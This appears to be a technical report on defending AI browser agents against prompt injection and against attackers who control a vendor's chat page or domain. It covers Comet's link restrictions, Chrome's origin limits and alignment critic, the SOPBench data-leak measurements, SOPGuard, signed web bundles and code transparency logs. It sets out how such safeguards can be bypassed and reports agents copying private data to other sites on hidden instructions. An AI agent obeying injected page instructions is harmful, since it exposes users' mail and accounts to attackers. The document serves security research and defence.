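Comet has one control that depends on how a request began. A link to Perplexity's search page can include a question after `q=`, so any website could offer a link containing a request for Comet to open the user's bank and email a screenshot to a stranger. This resembles an older attack, cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which one site makes the browser send another site a request that appears to come from the user.

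Comet sets a value called `local_search_enabled` to false if the question came from a `q=` link or the user arrived from another website, so that the assistant can answer the question but can't navigate or use the agent's tools. The tools stay on for questions from the address bar and Perplexity's onboarding pages. When Yashar and Shelev tested a link, Comet set the value to false and the link couldn't start any tools.

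The setting was not tested against a script on a compromised Perplexity page, but such a script could probably bypass it. A direct tool call contains no question whose origin the extension could check. If Perplexity serves the onboarding pages from an origin the attacker controls, the attacker can also submit a prompt from there. Text typed into the address bar is better evidence of what the user wants, because a web page can't type there.

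### Confirmation outside the page

Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that browsers reserve some sensitive actions for real users, through an interface that web pages can't control. If the browser draws the confirmation in its own window, a script on the vendor's page can request a payment but can't approve it.

Chrome's agent asks the user for confirmation at three points, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). It asks before opening sites on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and before signing in with a password saved in Google's password manager. The model never sees the password. The agent also tries to stop before a purchase, a message or another step with serious consequences. The site check follows a fixed list, but this last check requires the browser to recognise that a step is serious. Parker, who works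 on Chrome's security team, says Google is still improving how well it does so.

The window's wording also affects how much protection it gives. A captured chat page can't click "Allow", but it can display a message claiming that doing so will restore a lost conversation. The browser should therefore state in the window exactly what it is about to do, such as the recipient and text of an email it will send, and ignore any description the page supplies.

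### Giving the agent an origin policy

Another group of defences restricts the agent's access to data across sites. Researchers designed them mainly to stop prompt injection, and most work less well against an attacker who gives orders from a trusted origin.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner measured how much access agents had by building harmless test pages on two domains. A page might say that Alice likes cats, with a frame from the other domain inside it. They then asked each agent to summarise the page, answer questions about it or type into it. Their results from January and February 2026 differed widely:

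| Agent | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Read a masked password | Typed into a page when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, through auto browse |
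| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Comet's memory also carried information between sites. Near the end of the tests, it listed seven animals that Alice liked, drawing on earlier conversations and pages.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner stress that they recorded what each agent did, which may be less than it was able to do. This matters for Edge, where Copilot told them it couldn't control elements on a site and ignored frames, but scripts on the Copilot page could use tools that the chat didn't offer. Testing through the chat can therefore make a browser look safer than it is against an attacker who has taken over the vendor's page.

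In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent carries private data from one site to another. Their benchmark, SOPBench, pairs ten kinds of private page, such as email and banking, with five kinds of page where someone could collect the data, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The agent completes a task on the private page, then visits the second page, which contains hidden instructions to write down what it saw on the first. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the instructions requested.

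Each pairing was run only three times on Comet and Atlas, because those browsers had to be operated by hand. In total, violations occurred in 99 of 150 runs on Atlas with GPT-5.5 and 92 of 150 on Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, went through up to 100 runs per pairing. With GPT-5.4, its violation rate ranged from 3% (personnel data copied to Reddit) to 100% (most data copied to Google Forms).

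When the private page appeared in a frame inside the other page, BrowserOS copied private data even without an attack. It did this in every run when asked to summarise the page and write the summary into a text box. It did not do this when the two pages were separate and contained no hidden instructions.

The same researchers built a defence called SOPGuard and added it to BrowserOS. It works in three steps:

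1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the agent summarises or combines data, the new text gets the labels of everything used to make it.
3. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, a pop-up names the two origins and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero. Transfers that the user approves don't count as violations, so this result means that no data crossed between sites without the user's approval. It doesn't show how often real users would approve a malicious transfer.

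Tasks took only 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and BrowserOS completed about as many of them as before. On Mind2Web, a standard set of web tasks, its score with GPT-5.4 fell from 0.328 to 0.324, which is within normal variation.

The second step relies on the agent's own model to identify which earlier data a new text came from. If the model misses a source, SOPGuard may let the text through without a warning. The researchers compared the models' labels with those of human annotators, dividing the number of origins in both sets by the number in either. The two stronger models averaged at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match.

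SOPGuard would face a different problem if an attacker took over a trusted page. Suppose the attacker's script on the vendor's chat page requests the text of the user's inbox. The inbox and the chat page have different origins, so a strict version of the rule would require the user's approval. But the chat page needs text from other pages to answer ordinary questions. If the vendor exempts it to avoid constant prompts, the attacker can read the inbox without the user's approval.

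### Google's origin limits

Google's version, called Agent Origin Sets, gives the agent a list of permitted origins for each task. The agent may read pages on all of these origins, but may click and type on only some of them. A separate component that receives no web content decides whether each new origin is relevant to the task. If a frame's origin isn't on the list, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model.

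A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action against the user's goal and can block it. It receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered page, so an attacker can't influence it just by writing instructions on the page. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the agent's model to known public ones, because the model could otherwise hide private data in an address.

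Parker says the first version tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act. This may explain why, a few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Gemini reading frames from other sites. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) repeated that Chrome limits the agent to relevant origins, but didn't say whether Google had added the read-only list.

Hiding frames also leaves a gap, because many sites load scripts from advertisers and other companies, and those scripts can write text directly into the page. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that this text has the site's own origin, so Chrome's check treats it as the site's. On 1,270 real web pages, standard browser records attributed 58.7% of the elements from outside companies to the site itself.

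Both the list and the critic check actions against the user's goal, so they offer little protection if the attacker can write that goal. Code on a captured chat page could prompt the agent to find the latest security code in the user's email and enter it into a certain form. The email site and the form's site would both be relevant to that goal, and each step would serve it. Chrome's fixed confirmations would still apply. The limits would work better if the goal came from a box that the browser controlled. Nobody has published a test of this attack on Chrome.

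Trail of Bits suggests a simpler rule, based on the sites whose content has entered a conversation. If there are none, the agent can make any request. If there is one, it can contact only that site, and if there are several, it can contact none. This would stop many prompt injections, because a hostile page and a private page couldn't both influence a request. But the vendor's page can send data over the internet itself. If an attacker controlled that page, it could have the agent read one mailbox and return the text, then pass the text to the attacker without the agent contacting another site.

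Iqbal explicitly excludes this kind of attacker from INTACT, a defence described in October 2026. INTACT shows the model one element of a page at a time, so that text in an advertisement can't affect a decision about the checkout button. It also assumes that the software that carries out the agent's decisions is sound. In a browser that takes commands from a chat page, that page is effectively part of this software.

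Limits on the agent's tools depend less on who gives the order. If a tool can't open local files, no one can use it to open them, whether the order comes from the user, a hostile web page or a compromised page on the vendor's site. Similarly, an agent without the user's cookies can't read the user's mailbox for any of them.

### More prompts and fewer features

Several of these defences ultimately rely on the user to answer a prompt. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier studies showing that people often miss warnings, and that frequent prompts tire them and make them behave less securely. A user who has approved twenty harmless transfers may well approve a harmful one without reading the prompt. Claude's "Act without asking" mode suggests that vendors expect some users to reject prompts altogether.

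More accurate rules can reduce the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues compared SOPGuard with a cautious method that labelled every new text with the origins of all the pages the agent had visited. Most of the cautious method's labels were wrong, and it would have caused many needless warnings. Detecting hostile pages instead was no better, as none of the five detectors the researchers tested combined few misses with few false alarms. WebSentinel, for example, caught nearly every hostile page but also flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones, depending on the site.

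INTACT prompts the user for consent only on riskier steps, such as using an outside company's booking form. In tests on 1,091 web pages, 12.8% of attacks got past its planning stage, and these could at most trigger a consent prompt. The figure for a conventional agent was 73.1%. However, isolating each element disrupted 3.7% of tasks, and planning took longer.

Stricter rules remove whole features. Parker describes an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and adds them to a basket at an online shop. Trail of Bits' rule would block this as soon as the conversation contained both sites, while SOPGuard would prompt the user before copying the list to the shop. When the user clicks a "Summarize page" button, Firefox's AI Mode, the most restricted product in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, receives only the page's title and text. It can't fill in forms, so it can't leak another site's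 data into one.

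## Verifying the code instead of the host that served it

Even an allowlist limited to one exact host can admit an attacker who controls what that host serves. Several designs avoid this by checking the code, or the key used to sign it, before giving a page any power over the browser.

Suppose an attacker hijacks the DNS records of `vendor.example` for four and a half hours, as happened to `cow.fi`, and obtains a valid certificate. The attacker then serves a page at `chat.vendor.example` whose script commands the browser to read the user's email. A bridge that checks only the origin will carry out the command. Each design below would handle this page differently.

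### Interfaces built into the browser

Brave's Leo loads its interface from files inside the browser, at the internal address `brave://leo-ai`. Brave has to send out a signed update to change those files. Yashar and Shelev conclude that this effectively rules out remote XSS attacks on the interface.

If the vendor in the example used this design, the hijacker's page would be an ordinary website with no bridge to call. But if the built-in interface sent the user's questions to a server under `vendor.example`, the hijacker could still read them and reply in the model's place, perhaps with commands for the agent. The vendor would have to protect that connection separately, for example with certificate pinning.

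A local page is also not enough if it takes commands from a remote one. Edge's outer Copilot page and Claude's Chrome extension are packaged code, but each accepts requests from a website. Both vendors would need to move the controls into the packaged code and stop accepting commands from the website.

Leo can now act on web pages, although Yashar and Shelev described it as unable to in April 2026. In May, Brave made its agent, AI browsing, available in all release channels to users who turn on an experimental setting. They start the agent from Leo, and it works in a separate browser profile without the cookies from their everyday browsing. An attacker who took control of the agent would therefore find only the accounts the user had signed in to within that profile.

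### Signed web packages

Google's Isolated Web Apps separate a web app from its website. The developer packages the app's pages and scripts into a single file, called a signed web bundle, and signs it with a private key. The app's address begins with `isolated-app://`, followed by an identifier derived from the matching public key, so controlling a domain name doesn't let anyone claim the address.

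Chromium's *Isolated Web Apps* describes how the browser loads a page from such a bundle:

1. The browser receives a request for an `isolated-app://` address and finds the bundle with that identifier.
2. If it has already checked the bundle and kept a reader open for it, it goes straight to step 6.
3. Otherwise, it reads the integrity block, the part of the file that holds the signatures, and checks that it is valid.
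4. It verifies the signatures. If anyone has changed the bundle since the developer signed it, this check fails. ChromeOS does this only at installation, because Chromium's developers consider the user's storage there safe from tampering.
5. It reads the bundle's description of its contents and checks, among other things, that every address uses the `isolated-app:` scheme.
6. It finds the requested page in the bundle and returns it.

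The page then runs under a Content Security Policy that allows JavaScript only from the bundle but allows WebAssembly, a compiled form of program code, from any source. A vendor that fetched WebAssembly from its website would be trusting the host again.

An agent extension can list an `isolated-app://` address under `externally_connectable`. In principle, Perplexity could therefore replace `https://*.perplexity.ai/*` with the address of one signed app. The hijacker's page would then fail the allowlist check. If the hijacked domain also hosted the app's updates, the hijacker could withhold them or offer a fake update, but couldn't sign the fake.

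This design might also stop attacks by other extensions. Google says an extension connected to an Isolated Web App can exchange messages with it but can't insert content into it. LayerX took over Claude by inserting a script into `claude.ai`. That method would fail against a signed app if Chrome enforced this rule.

Isolated Web Apps don't currently suit an AI sidebar because they must run in their own window and other pages can't embed them in a frame. At launch, only administrators of managed Chromebooks could install them. Since Chrome 143, administrators have been able to install or update only apps on a list that Google controls. Ferens (2025) said in *PSA* that the same restriction would apply on Windows, Mac and Linux once managed apps launched there. In May 2026, Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* still listed Isolated Web Apps among upcoming changes to Chrome.

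### Public logs of web code

A vendor can keep its chat page on a website and publish a record of every version. Meta has done this since 2022 with Code Verify, a browser extension for the web versions of WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. Meta publishes a manifest, a list of hashes of the site's script and style files, and sends one hash covering the whole manifest to Cloudflare, which acts as an independent auditor (Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues, 2026, *Improving the Trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*).

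When a user opens the site, the extension hashes each file, compares the results with the manifest in the page, and checks the manifest's hash with Cloudflare. If an intruder alters the page for one victim, either a file won't match the manifest or the manifest won't match Cloudflare's record. The extension has to fetch each file again to hash it, so a malicious server could try to send a clean copy the second time. To prevent this, the extension invalidates the tab if the second copy doesn't come from the browser's cache.

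WAICT, short for Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency, would extend this idea to any website and build the checks into the browser. Rosenberg, in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, describes the proposed log as a chain of hashes. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the hashes of a site's first three manifests and H is a hash function, the chain is:

- c₁ = H(m₁)
- c₂ = H(c₁, m₂)
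- c₃ = H(c₂, m₃)

Changing m₁ would change c₁, and therefore c₂ and c₃. To prove that m₃ is in the log, the site supplies c₂ and m₃. The browser computes c₃ from these and compares it with the recorded value.

A transparency service combines the latest values from all participating sites into a tree. Independent organisations, called witnesses, check that each site's log has only grown, then sign the hash at the top of the tree. The site sends the signatures and proofs with its page, so the browser doesn't have to contact anyone else. Browsers come with a list of participating sites, so an attacker can't avoid the check by leaving out the proofs.

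Suppose an intruder on the vendor's server wants to send a malicious script to one user, Alice, while everyone else gets the normal page. The intruder has four options:

- **Change the script but keep the real manifest.** The hashes don't match, so Alice's browser blocks the script.
- **Send Alice a new manifest without logging it.** The intruder has no valid proof for it, so the browser rejects the page.
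- **Log the new manifest.** Alice's browser runs the script, but the log now contains a version that the vendor never released.
- **Withdraw the site from the system.** The service records the withdrawal. Under a proposed 24-hour waiting period, browsers would reject unlogged pages until the next day.

The vendor can spot an intruder's version by counting the log's entries. If the vendor has made 41 releases and the log contains 42, someone else has published one. The log doesn't show who received that version, but the entry remains even if the intruder removes the script from the server an hour later.

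Investigators might still have trouble obtaining the malicious script, because the log contains only hashes and the code is stored on a separate file host that the site names. An attacker who controls the site's entry could probably name a host that never responds, leaving proof of an unauthorised release but no public copy of the code.

The hijacker of `vendor.example` could also log a page, because the transparency service checks only that an applicant controls the domain. The browser would then run the script. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the log's aim as "Detection, not prevention!" Four and a half hours is long enough for the hijacker to copy a mailbox before anyone reacts.

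An optional addition could stop a hijack this short by letting a site list the developers who must sign its code and making browsers wait 24 hours before accepting a change to that list. The hijacker couldn't produce the developers' signatures and would lose the domain before a new list took effect. In a GitHub comment on the service worker standard, Zoltu (2026) objected that someone who compromises a site's release process can probably change both the app and its verification file. The waiting period would not help if that attacker could also obtain the developers' signatures.

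Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) announced an early WAICT prototype in May, available through a setting in Firefox Nightly, the browser's test edition. A related extension, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT*, already checks developers' signatures and blocks participating sites that fail. WEBCAT was still in alpha with its 29 September 2026 release and had 32 users about a week and a half later.

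### Origins tied to keys

The idea of adding a key to a page's origin dates from long before AI browsers. Karlof, Shankar and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamic Pharming Attacks and Locked Same-Origin Policies for Web Browsers*, proposed two versions to protect users from false DNS answers. A University of Auckland presentation of the paper by Huy Van M. summarises them:

- The weak policy separates pages with valid certificates from pages with certificate errors. It had a false-positive rate of about 0.05%.
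- The strong policy treats pages as having the same origin only if the server's public key matches as well as the scheme, host and port. It had a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, so it broke more legitimate sites.

The weak policy wouldn't stop the hijacker in the example, because the hijacker has a valid certificate. That certificate contains a different key from the vendor's, so under the strong policy the false page has a different origin from the real one. A bridge that accepted only the vendor's key would ignore the false page.

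Jackson and Barth found a way around the strong policy. Suppose a user opens the real chat page just before the hijack, and the page later imports another script from `chat.vendor.example`. The hijacker can let the page load normally and supply only that script. The script's address doesn't specify which key its server should have, so the browser runs the script with the real page's privileges.

They proposed putting the key in the address, using an existing proposal called a YURL, so that every import specifies the key it expects. They also worked with Mozilla on a narrower rule for Firefox 2.0.0.15, which stopped signed archives from importing scripts that were unsigned or signed by someone else. Isolated Web Apps combine both ideas by deriving their address from a key and requiring their JavaScript to come from the signed bundle.

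Key changes make these schemes hard to deploy on ordinary websites. A large site may use several servers with different keys, and under the strong policy its owner has to publish a file listing them. The browser can't tell a routine key replacement from a hijack. If the owner loses the key, showing control of the domain isn't enough to prove ownership, because a hijacker can do that too.

WAICT deliberately lets site owners leave the system even after losing all their keys, to avoid the risk of lockouts that ended certificate pinning through website headers. The 24-hour wait is a compromise that lets the real owner recover but lasts longer than many hijacks.

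### Attacks that pass the checks

The designs differ most when an intruder controls the web server. The proposal *Isolated Web Apps* notes that a signing key can stay offline. A server, however, needs its TLS key to accept connections, so an intruder there can serve a malicious page over a valid TLS connection.

| Design | Hijack of the chat host | Intruder on the web server | Malicious official release | Compromised backend |
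|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface built into the browser | Blocks the false page | Blocks the altered page | Runs it | Accepts its commands |
| Signed web package | Blocks the false page | Blocks the altered page | Runs it | Accepts its commands |
| Public log without developer signatures | Runs a false page if the attacker logs it | Runs an altered page if the attacker logs it | Runs it and keeps a record | Accepts its commands, with no record |
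| Strong key-bound origin | Blocks the false page, but not always a false import | Runs the altered page | Runs it | Accepts its commands |

A thief with the vendor's signing key can make a malicious update that passes every signature check, but still has to deliver it. For an Isolated Web App, this would mean controlling the address that lists the app's updates. With both the key and that address, the thief could reach every installed copy. Chrome checks for updates every four to six hours, so many copies could receive the malicious version within a working day.

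A dishonest employee, or an attacker who has tampered with the build, can get the vendor's normal process to sign malicious code without stealing a key. Rosenberg acknowledges that transparency neither detects malicious code nor prevents its distribution. It gives auditors a chance to find the code and victims proof of what they ran, but only if somebody looks.

None of these designs can detect false commands sent over a backend channel like Comet's, because the code on the user's computer is unchanged. Even the strict rules for Isolated Web Apps allow WebSocket connections to outside servers.

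### Slower updates, lost keys and dependence on the browser maker

A vendor that moves its interface from a website into the browser can no longer fix it instantly, because changes have to wait for a browser update. Google planned to release new versions of Chrome every two weeks instead of every four, starting on 8 September 2026, according to Rafa (2026), in *Chrome Browser*. Vendors can also issue urgent fixes between scheduled releases, but a user who leaves the browser open may not install them immediately.

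Signed packages needn't be so slow, since Chrome checks for new versions several times a day. With WAICT, the vendor would have to wait for the transparency service to add its new manifest and for the witnesses to sign the tree. It would also have to collect fresh proofs, perhaps once a week, even if its page hadn't changed. The delays would inconvenience a company that updates its chat page many times a day, but they are probably worth accepting to protect a page that can read the user's email.

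Losing a key is a bigger problem because an app's identifier comes from its key. Google initially warned that changing the identifier after a theft would create a new app that couldn't update the old one. It now lets developers replace a key while keeping the same identifier. According to Ferens and Renzulli's *Key rotation*, the developer emails Google from an address agreed in advance, and Google responds within one business week.

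After the change, Chrome blocks installed copies that don't have a valid signature, so developers who still have the old key should sign the app with both keys beforehand and wait at least three days for users to update. Developers who have lost the old key have to ask Google for help.

This recovery process depends partly on the domain again. If the agreed email address is under `vendor.example`, a hijacker who controls the domain's records could send and receive mail there and request a new key. Google would still review the request, and the hijack might end before Google replied, but an address on a separate domain would be safer.

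The process also makes Google the final judge of which key belongs to an app. To get on Google's list, a developer must belong to its early adopter programme and show that neither ordinary web features nor browser extensions can do the job. Anthropic's assistant already works as an extension, so it might not qualify. Google, which has its own AI assistant, would also be deciding whether a competitor could use the safer design, which raises a concern similar to the complaints about its Hangouts extension.

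Perplexity and Microsoft have less reason to worry about this dependence, because each makes the browser that its assistant runs in. Their users already have to trust that browser with every page they open. Either company could move its controls into the browser without Google's permission or a new web standard.

Apart from Brave, Firefox shows the clearest sign of this approach. Mozilla keeps chat code for an AI window in the browser's own source tree, although this alone doesn't show where every command to its assistant comes from. Mozilla is also developing WAICT, and Google is developing Isolated Web Apps, but the documents describing them don't present either as a way to control a browser's AI agent.
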